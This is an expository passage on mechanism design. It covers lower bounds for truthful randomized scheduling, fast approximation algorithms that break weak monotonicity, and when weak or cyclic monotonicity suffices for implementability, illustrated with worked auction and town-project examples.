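Three papers from November 2026 raised the bound to (n + 1)/2, which holds for every mechanism that is truthful in expectation and therefore for every universally truthful one. They are *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026), *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), and Li's paper. Anastasiadis and colleagues developed their proof in discussions with AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6.

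The number comes from a star in which each shared task takes 1 hour on either the root or its leaf, and the root has an extra 1-hour task. If a mechanism treats the machines alike and decides each task separately, the root gets each of the n − 1 shared tasks with probability 1/2. Its expected working time is then 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours, while the best schedule takes 1 hour. With four machines, the root's expected working time is 2.5 hours.

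A mechanism might avoid this outcome by making a machine's chance of getting one task depend on its times for the others, but the proofs show that this can't help enough. For random mechanisms, weak monotonicity implies that a machine's chance of getting a task can't rise when only its time for that task rises. That isn't enough for the proofs, which also use the honest owner's utility as a function of the reported times. The slope of this function gives the machine's chance of getting each task. The machines' chances of getting each task add up to 1, so the slopes of their utility functions constrain one another.

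The proofs use this connection in different ways. Anastasiadis and colleagues add many spare tasks that some machine can do in zero time, average the mechanism over them, and show that parallel tasks then no longer affect each other's allocation in the way that matters for the root's utility. Wang and colleagues measure how the allocation of one task depends on which other tasks are present. They show that any truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio can be replaced by another with almost the same ratio, in which no group of n or more tasks has a joint effect beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups.

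Li also constructs a mechanism with a ratio of exactly (n + 1)/2 for seven or more machines. The best ratio is 2 for three machines and about 1.506 for two, slightly above the general bound of 1.5. The best ratio for four, five and six machines is still unknown.

### Fast algorithms that fail the condition

In scheduling, the organiser's goal conflicts with truthfulness. Maximising total value is always compatible with truthfulness, but in auctions of many different items, the maximum often takes too long to compute. Designers then use fast approximation algorithms, which may violate weak monotonicity even when they come close to the highest total value.

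*Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) gives an example with television advertising. Two advertisers compete for three slots, and everyone knows who watches each slot. Viewers 1 to 5 watch slot 1, viewers 6 to 10 watch slot 2, and viewers 3 to 8 watch slot 3. An advertiser's only private information is how much it values reaching a viewer, and reaching the same viewer twice adds nothing. At each step, a greedy algorithm assigns one slot to one advertiser, choosing the pair that adds the most value.

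Suppose the first advertiser's value per viewer is 1. If the second advertiser's is 1.1, the algorithm starts by giving the second advertiser slot 3, which has the most viewers. Each remaining slot would then add only two new viewers for the second advertiser but five for the first, so the first gets both slots. If the second advertiser's value is 0.9 instead, the first advertiser gets slot 3, and the second gets the other two slots and reaches all ten viewers.

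| Second advertiser's value per viewer | Viewers reached under the greedy algorithm | Total value | Viewers reached in the best allocation | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 16.6 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 15.4 |

The algorithm loses less than 3% of the possible value in both cases, but it moves the second advertiser from six viewers to ten when the advertiser's value per viewer falls from 1.1 to 0.9. This is the wrong direction, because the fall reduces the value of reaching ten viewers by 2 and the value of reaching six by only 1.2. No payments can prevent lies here, since the extra charge for ten viewers would have to be at least 4.4 and at most 3.6.

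### How designers repair such algorithms

If each bidder's private information is a single number, designers can often change the algorithm so that a higher bid never hurts the bidder's chances of winning. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* (Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, 2002) presents greedy auctions for bidders who each want one particular bundle, with payments that make the auctions truthful.

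Changing a rule to make it monotone may reduce the quality of its result. *Secondary Spectrum Auctions for Symmetric and Submodular Bidders* (2011) describes a greedy algorithm for assigning radio channels that accepts a bidder who bids 3 but drops the same bidder at a bid of 4. This happens because the algorithm makes a second pass over the bidders, so each acceptance depends on other bids in complicated ways. A modified version is monotone, but its guarantee is weaker by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of bidders.

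A rule that runs two monotone algorithms and keeps the result with the higher total value may not be monotone, because a winner who bids more could make the rule switch to the other algorithm's result, in which that bidder loses. *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing* (2009) describes a remedy by Mu'alem and Nisan, who require each algorithm to be "bitonic", meaning that a higher bid never lowers the total value the algorithm finds when the bidder wins and never raises it when the bidder loses. A winner who bids more then can't cause such a switch.

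Another repair keeps exact maximisation but reduces the number of alternatives. The organiser fixes a smaller set of allocations in advance, chooses the one with the highest total value and charges Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. This rule is weakly monotone because the other agents' total value for each alternative still cancels in the proof. When there are many identical units, the organiser can reduce the set by selling them only in large blocks. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) reports that an auction of this type by Dobzinski and Nisan runs quickly and always achieves at least half of the highest possible total value.

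Reducing the alternatives doesn't work for every problem. In *vertex cover*, the organiser must buy a set of nodes in a network, called a cover, that includes at least one end of every link, as when a city puts cameras at junctions so that every street has one. Suppose the organiser excludes one cover from which no node could be removed without leaving a link uncovered. If the nodes in that cover cost nothing and all others cost 1, the best cover is free but every cover still allowed costs at least 1, so the ratio between the two costs has no limit.

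*Truthful Mechanism Design for Multidimensional Covering Problems* (Minooei and Swamy, 2012) studies vertex cover when one owner may have several nodes. Many standard algorithms that find a cover costing at most twice the minimum are monotone, or need only simple changes to become so, when each owner has one node, but several of them violate weak monotonicity when an owner may have two.

Minooei and Swamy instead use threshold mechanisms, which buy a node when its reported cost is below a limit that its owner can't influence. The owner's costs for other nodes then don't affect whether the organiser buys that node, so weak monotonicity holds node by node. The hard part is setting the limits so that the purchased nodes cover every link, which they do by splitting the problem into simpler ones in which each owner has a single node. If there are n nodes and no owner has more than r of them, the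 cost is at most on the order of r² log n times the lowest possible.

Designers can also leave the algorithm as it is and change how people bid. *Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation* (2009) places an approximation algorithm inside an ascending auction. In each round, the algorithm selects provisional winners, and every provisional loser must either double their bid or stop raising it for good. In the simplest setting, this gives bidders dominant strategies, but the approximation guarantee worsens by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the highest possible value.

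### Passing some of the test

One violation rules out a choice rule, but finding none among the pairs examined doesn't show that the remaining pairs pass. For example, under the max-min rule, changing agent 2's values for g1 and g2 from 10 and 4 to 10 and 0.5 again moves agent 2 from g2 to g1. This pair passes because only the value of g2 has fallen. The greedy advertising algorithm also passes if one compares only values per viewer above 1. In that range, the second advertiser reaches six viewers at values below 2.5 and all ten at values above 2.5, so a higher value never brings fewer viewers.

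A violation also rules out a choice rule only if both valuations are possible. Suppose agent 1's values are always 2 and 1, and agent 2's can only be 10 and 4 or 10 and 0.5. The max-min rule is then implementable, with any extra charge for g1 from 6 to 9.5. If agent 2's values can also be 2 and 0.5, the rule can't be implemented. Checking every pair of valuations in the domain is enough to show that a rule is implementable on some domains, but not on others.

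## When is weak monotonicity also sufficient?

Weak monotonicity is sufficient when a deterministic rule chooses among finitely many alternatives and each agent's domain is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its valuations. When a domain is not convex, suitable payments may exist for each pair of valuations but not for all valuations at once.

### A rule that passes for every pair but has no payments

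Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with three alternatives and three possible valuations. The alternatives could be selling a bidder nothing, one unit or two units of some good:

| Type | Value of nothing | Value of one unit | Value of two units | The rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | one unit |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | two units |

All three pairs satisfy weak monotonicity. From type 1 to type 2, the choice moves from nothing to one unit, and the value of one unit rises by 5. From type 2 to type 3, the choice moves from one unit to two. The value of two units falls by 10, but the value of one unit falls by 20. From type 3 to type 1, the choice moves from two units to nothing, and the value of two units falls by 5.

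Prices can therefore prevent lies within each pair of types. For types 1 and 2, one unit must cost 55 to 60 more than nothing. For types 2 and 3, two units must cost 25 to 35 more than one, and for types 1 and 3, two units must cost 70 to 75 more than nothing. But if getting nothing is free, one unit must cost at least 55 and two units at least 55 + 25 = 80. Type 3 values two units at only 75, so it would lie to receive nothing and pay nothing.

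Weak monotonicity can be insufficient even when the domain is connected. Suppose the bidder can have any valuation on the sides of the triangle whose corners are the three types. The rule gives nothing on the side from type 1 to type 3, two units on the side from type 3 to type 2, and one unit on the side from type 2 back to type 1, with each corner belonging to the side that starts there. This rule is still weakly monotone, but truthfulness would require price gaps of exactly 55, 25 and 75, which is impossible because the first two would have to add up to the third.

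Ashlagi and colleagues explain failures of this kind through the honest agent's utility, which changes along a path at the same rate as the value of the chosen alternative. From type 1 to type 3, the bidder gets nothing, so utility stays the same. It rises by 10 from type 3 to type 2, as the value of two units goes from 75 to 85, and falls by 5 from type 2 back to type 1, as the value of one unit goes from 60 to 55. The bidder then has the original valuation but would need a utility 5 higher than before.

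If the domain also contains the inside of the triangle, weak monotonicity detects the problem. Take the valuation 0, 54 and 77, which is a weighted average of the three types. Every possible choice there violates the condition:

- If the bidder gets nothing, the pair with type 3 fails, because two units are worth 2 more than they are to type 3.
- If the bidder gets one unit, the pair with type 1 fails, because one unit is worth 1 less than it is to type 1.
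- If the bidder gets two units, the pair with type 2 fails, because two units are worth 8 less than they are to type 2 and one unit only 6 less.

### Cyclic monotonicity and Rochet's theorem

Cyclic monotonicity extends the comparison of two types to cycles of any length. Hold the others' reports fixed, and write f(v) for the choice and p(v) for the payment when the agent reports v. For any two valuations v and u, let

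L(v, u) = u(f(u)) − u(f(v)).

This is how much more an agent with valuation u values the alternative from an honest report than the alternative from a report of v. If honesty costs more than this amount extra, the agent will report v instead. Truthfulness therefore requires

p(u) − p(v) ≤ L(v, u)

for every v and u. We can picture the valuations as points and L(v, u) as the length of an arrow from v to u. A length may be negative. A rule is cyclically monotone if no route along the arrows that ends where it started has a negative total length. In symbols, every finite list of valuations v₁, …, vₖ must satisfy

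L(v₁, v₂) + L(v₂, v₃) + … + L(vₖ, v₁) ≥ 0.

For two valuations v and u with choices a and b, this means that u(b) − u(a) + v(a) − v(b) ≥ 0, which is weak monotonicity.

Rochet (1987) proved that a rule is implementable exactly when it is cyclically monotone. Mishra and Roy (2013), in *Implementation in multidimensional dichotomous domains*, credit the directed-graph version to Gui, Müller and Vohra.

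The condition is necessary because the payments cancel when we add up the truthfulness constraints around a cycle, so the cycle's total length must be at least zero.

The proof of sufficiency uses the same idea as Tian and Hu's proof for general preferences. Each type v pays p(v), the length of the shortest route to v from a fixed starting valuation r, or the greatest lower bound of the route lengths if there is no shortest route. This bound is finite because adding the arrow from v back to r turns any route from r to v into a cycle. The cycle's length is at least zero, so the route's length is at least −L(v, r). These payments make the rule truthful because a route to u can go through v, so p(u) ≤ p(v) + L(v, u).

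In the example, the arrow from type 1 to type 3 has length 75, the arrow from type 3 to type 2 has length 60 − 85 = −25, and the arrow from type 2 to type 1 has length −55. This cycle has length −5, so each extra trip around it shortens the route by 5 and no shortest route exists. The opposite cycle has positive length, 60 + 35 − 70 = 25, so it doesn't cause this problem. If type 3 valued two units at 80 instead of 75, the first cycle would have length zero. The shortest routes from type 1 would then give payments of 0, 55 and 80, and the bidder would have no reason to lie.

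Cyclic monotonicity also means that no exchange of alternatives among finitely many types can raise the sum of their values for what they get. Weak monotonicity requires this only for swaps between two types. Under the rule, the types' values total 0 + 60 + 75 = 135. Giving type 1 one unit, type 2 two units and type 3 nothing would raise the total to 55 + 85 + 0 = 140, so the rule violates cyclic monotonicity. *Optimal Transport in Economics* describes the same test for matching markets, where it checks whether exchanging partners would raise total output.

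The theorem also holds for ex post incentive compatibility with interdependent values, if the other agents' signals stay fixed around each cycle. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) gives a proof.

### Which cycles matter

With finitely many alternatives, we don't need to check cycles longer than the number of alternatives. Mishra and Roy call this folklore and prove it. If a cycle has more types than there are alternatives, two of its types must get the same alternative. Since the length L(v, u) depends on v only through the alternative f(v), we can exchange the arrows that leave these two types without changing any lengths. This splits the cycle into two shorter ones with the same total length. If the original cycle was negative, at least one of the shorter ones is too.

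With two alternatives, we only need to check cycles of two types, so weak monotonicity is sufficient on every domain. With three alternatives, we also need to check cycles of three types. The shortcut for testing pairs uses the smallest lead of each alternative over each other one. Extending it to three types takes only two more sums, one for each direction around the three alternatives. In the example, the smallest leads are −55 for nothing over one unit, −25 for one unit over two, and 75 for two units over nothing. Their sum is −5, so the rule fails the test.

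The number of cycles grows quickly with the number of alternatives. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs but 1,112,073 cycles. Shortest-path algorithms can find a negative cycle without listing them all, but it is harder to prove that a rule defined by a formula or an algorithm has no negative cycle on an infinite domain. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025) studies a buyer with a fixed budget and sellers who may each own several items. It describes the cycle and pair characterisations of truthfulness as difficult to use in such problems.

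### The proof for order-based domains

Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that weak monotonicity, a condition on pairs of valuations, is sufficient on two families of domains. Each starts from an order on the alternatives, in which one alternative ranks above another if the agent always values it at least as much. In an auction, for example, a bundle may always be worth at least as much as any smaller bundle it contains.

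In the first family, the domain contains every list of nonnegative values that respects the order. Such a domain is called rich, though Kazumura and colleagues use the word differently. The order may be empty, in which case the agent can have any nonnegative values.

In the second family, values have upper limits, but the order must rank every pair of alternatives, as it does with identical units. The lowest alternative is worth zero, and each step up the order adds a marginal value. In one version, each marginal value can be anything from zero to its own limit. The other version also requires each marginal value, as a share of its limit, to be no larger than the one before. If the limits are all equal, this requirement is the usual assumption of diminishing marginal values. The order in the three-type example also ranks every pair of alternatives, but the domain is too small for the theorem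 to apply.

The proof for rich domains constructs prices from the choice rule. It starts by choosing a reference alternative that no other alternative always matches or beats. Suppose this is the library, and set its price to zero. For any other alternative x, let

P(x) = the largest lead of x over the library among valuations at which the rule picks the library.

If there is no largest lead, P(x) is the smallest number that no lead exceeds. In the shortcut's terms, P(x) is the negative of the library's smallest lead over x.

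Weak monotonicity makes these prices correct for every comparison with the library. An agent never gets x when their lead is below P(x) and never gets the library when it is above P(x).

The prices must also be correct for comparisons between two other alternatives. Suppose they are 5 for the park, 0 for the library and 1 for the road, and that Ann values the three projects at 8, 2 and 6. Her utility would be 3 from the park, 2 from the library and 5 from the road, so if the rule chose the park, she would want to lie to get the road.

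To show that this can't happen, the proof changes her valuation slightly so that the library falls between the other two:

| | Park | Library | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Original utility | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| New value | 8.5 | 4 | 6 |
| New utility | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |

At the new valuation, the rule can't pick the park, because Ann prefers the library to it at these prices. It can't pick the library either, because she prefers the road. So it must pick the road. But the road's value has not changed and the park's has risen by 0.5, so a switch from the park to the road violates weak monotonicity. The rule therefore can't have picked the park at the original valuation.

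The argument is the same with more alternatives, since the rule would have to switch to some alternative whose value had not changed. However, the order may require another alternative to be worth at least as much as the park. If the two are tied, the proof raises both values by the same small amount. The other alternative's price is at least as high as the park's, so the rule can't pick that alternative either. The proof also requires the changed valuation to belong to the domain, which richness guarantees.

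### Convex domains

Ashlagi and colleagues report that Gui, Müller and Vohra proved the same result in 2004 for every cube, a domain in which each value varies freely between its own limits. In 2005, Michael Saks and Lan Yu showed that every weakly monotone deterministic rule is implementable if there are finitely many alternatives and each agent's domain is convex. This covers the order-based domains too, because a weighted average of two valuations that respect an order also respects it.

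Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy's *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?* (2021) derives Saks and Yu's theorem from a more general result, and its proof helps explain the role of convexity. Where the regions of two alternatives touch, the price gap must equal the difference in value at that point. If three regions meet at one valuation, as Ann's do in the town, that valuation determines all three gaps, so they must be consistent.

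If the domain has no holes, the points where three regions meet make the price gaps around any loop through neighbouring regions add up to zero. A convex domain also contains the straight line between any two valuations, and one can use this line to show that truthfulness between neighbouring regions implies truthfulness between regions that do not touch. On the sides of the triangle, every two regions touch at a corner, but all three never meet because the loop surrounds a hole.

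Weak monotonicity can be insufficient even when the domain has no holes. If we remove the side between types 2 and 3 but keep its end points, the domain consists of two line segments that meet at type 1. This domain has no hole, but there are still no payments that make the rule truthful, because the three original types remain. The one-unit and two-unit regions no longer touch, and the straight line between them leaves the domain.

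On a convex domain, one can also test a rule using only nearby valuations. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy summarise a theorem from Archer and Kleinberg's *Truthful germs are contagious* (2014; first conference version 2008). A rule is implementable if it is weakly monotone near every valuation and the changes in honest utility around every sufficiently small triangle add up to zero. The theorem also covers infinitely many alternatives.

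If the payments are already known, truthfulness is simpler to test. Carroll's (2011) *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?* shows that a mechanism on a convex domain is truthful if no type gains by posing as a nearby type.

### Infinitely many alternatives or lotteries

Weak monotonicity may not be sufficient, even on a convex domain, when there are infinitely many possible results. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with two identical units and one buyer, whose marginal values v₁ and v₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer gets at least one unit with probability (v₁ + 2v₂)/3 and both units with probability v₂/3.

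This rule is weakly monotone. If the marginal values change by x and y, multiplying these changes by the changes in probability and adding the results gives

x(x + 2y)/3 + y²/3 = (x + y)²/3,

which is never negative. But the rule has no payments that make it truthful. Consider how much honest utility must rise when both marginal values go from 0 to 1:

| Order of changes | Rise from the first change | Rise from the second change | Total |
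|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ first, then v₂ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| v₂ first, then v₁ | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |

The total depends on the order because raising v₂ makes the buyer more likely to get a first unit, but raising v₁ does not make a second unit more likely. Since the two paths start and end at the same valuations, no utility function is consistent with both totals.

The failure does not require lotteries. A seller who could divide two goods might give the buyer (v₁ + 2v₂)/3 of the first good and v₂/3 of the second, where v₁ and v₂ are now the buyer's values per unit of each good. This deterministic rule has infinitely many alternatives and satisfies weak monotonicity, but no payments make it truthful.

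Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010), in *Supplement to "Monotonicity and Implementability"*, prove that weak monotonicity is also sufficient for random rules that use only finitely many lotteries, on every domain whose closure is convex. The closure is the domain plus every point that its valuations come arbitrarily close to. For example, if Ann's values can be any fractions but not irrational numbers, her domain has gaps everywhere, but its closure contains every possible valuation and is convex.

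### Types that are not lists of values

In many models, an agent's type is something other than a list of values, such as a location or an income. The types may then form a convex set even though the corresponding lists of values do not. Suppose a bus stop can go at either end or in the middle of a street 1 km long, and each resident's value for a site is minus its distance in kilometres. The residents' locations form a line segment. As we move from the left end to the middle, the value of the left site minus that of the middle site falls, while the value of the right site minus that of the middle site stays constant. From the middle to the right end, the first difference stays constant and the second rises. Plotted against each other, the two differences trace an L-shaped path, which is not convex.

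In *Convex Choice* (2024; latest version October 2026), Kartik and Kleiner prove that weak monotonicity is still sufficient here. They build on *Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments*, which shows that with finitely many alternatives, a convex set of types and continuous values, a rule is implementable exactly when it is implementable on every one-dimensional subset of the types.

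Kartik and Kleiner's theorem applies to rules that choose only finitely many alternatives. The types must form a convex set, values must vary continuously with the type, and the difference in value between any two alternatives must not both rise and fall along a straight line of types. The bus stop example meets these requirements because each difference moves in only one direction along the street.

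In two dimensions, plain distance does not satisfy the last requirement. Suppose two possible sites are 2 km apart, and a road passes through one of them at right angles to the line between them. A resident at that site values it 2 more than the other site, but this difference is smaller for residents farther along the road in either direction. If values fall with the square of the distance instead, the difference between any two sites is a linear function of location, and the theorem applies.

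The requirement is much stricter if it must also hold for lotteries. Kartik and Kleiner show that, under some technical conditions, it then holds only if either a single number captures everything about a type that matters for choices, or one can represent preferences by values that are linear in the type, apart from a constant for each alternative.

### Domains with gaps

Ashlagi and colleagues also prove a converse for random rules. It concerns the set of value differences between alternatives that an agent may have, since only these differences matter for incentives. If the set does not lie on a single line and its closure is not convex, some random rule with finitely many lotteries is weakly monotone but not implementable.

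When the set of differences has two dimensions, their proof fits a small triangle into a gap and builds a rule with three regions around it, as in the three-type example. Lotteries make this possible for a gap of any shape, because the boundary between two lotteries can have any slope. With deterministic choices, weak monotonicity fixes the direction of each boundary.

In three or more dimensions, a loop may be able to slide past a gap, as a rubber band can slide off a ball. The proof then uses a cycle of four types. Two of them lie on opposite sides of the gap but get the same lottery, so they must pay the same amount even though the straight line between them leaves the domain.

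This converse does not show that a deterministic rule will fail. The domain of gross substitutes, which economists use to study auctions and matching, is an important exception. A bidder's valuation has this property if raising the prices of some items never makes the bidder drop an item whose price has stayed the same.

The domain is not convex. Suppose one valuation assigns 10 to any bundle that includes item A or B, and another assigns 10 to any bundle that includes B or C. Both have the property, but their average does not. The average assigns 5 to A or C alone, and 10 to B alone or to A and C together. At prices of 3 for A, 6.5 for B and 3 for C, the bidder buys A and C for a utility of 4. If the price of A rises to 4, the bidder buys only B, for a utility of 3.5, and drops C although its price has not changed.

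Ashlagi and colleagues note that weak monotonicity is not sufficient for random rules on the gross-substitutes domain, but Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy prove that it is sufficient for deterministic ones. Their proof uses additive valuations, under which a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. The straight line from any gross-substitutes valuation to an additive one stays in the domain. Each region also contains an additive valuation with very high values for the items in the chosen bundle and very negative values for all others. These lines connect the regions well enough that the proof does not need the domain to be convex, though it does need the domain to allow negative values.

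### Alternatives that are either acceptable or not

Mishra and Roy study domains, which they call dichotomous, where weak monotonicity is not sufficient even for deterministic rules. An agent values every acceptable alternative at the same positive amount and the rest at zero. For example, a university department may value a new employee only if that person has the skills it needs. Both the amount and the set of acceptable alternatives are private. Dichotomous domains are not convex. The average of the valuations (2, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 3) is (2.5, 1, 1.5), which is outside the domain because its positive values differ.

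Applied to the town, one of their examples includes choices like these:

| Projects that Ann accepts | Her value for each of them | The town builds |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 4 | road |
| Park and library | 6 | park |
| Park and library | 3 | library |

Every pair satisfies weak monotonicity, but no prices make the mechanism truthful. When Ann accepts both the park and the library, she cares only about which is cheaper, so the two must cost the same. In the first row, she must not want the park, so it must cost at least 4 more than the road. In the last row, she must be willing to take the library, so it can cost at most 3 more than the road.

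If the domain is large enough, checking cycles of up to three types detects every such failure. Mishra and Roy require values to range over an interval starting at zero. They also require that, for every project Ann might accept and every value in the interval, one of her possible types accepts only that project and has that value. On these domains, a rule is implementable exactly when no cycle of two or three types has negative length, however many alternatives there are.

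Under such a rule, each project has a cutoff, and at least one cutoff is zero. If Ann's value is above the lowest cutoff among the projects she accepts, the town must build a project she accepts that has that cutoff. If her value is below it, the town must build a project with a cutoff of zero that she doesn't accept. In the full example, the cutoffs are 5 for the park, 2 for the library and 0 for the road. The town should therefore never build the park when Ann accepts both the park and the library, but it does in the second row.

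Auctions in which each bidder wants one particular bundle do not meet Mishra and Roy's requirement, because a bidder who accepts a bundle also accepts every bundle that contains it. For these auctions, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham had already shown that weak monotonicity is sufficient under an additional assumption about the choice rule.
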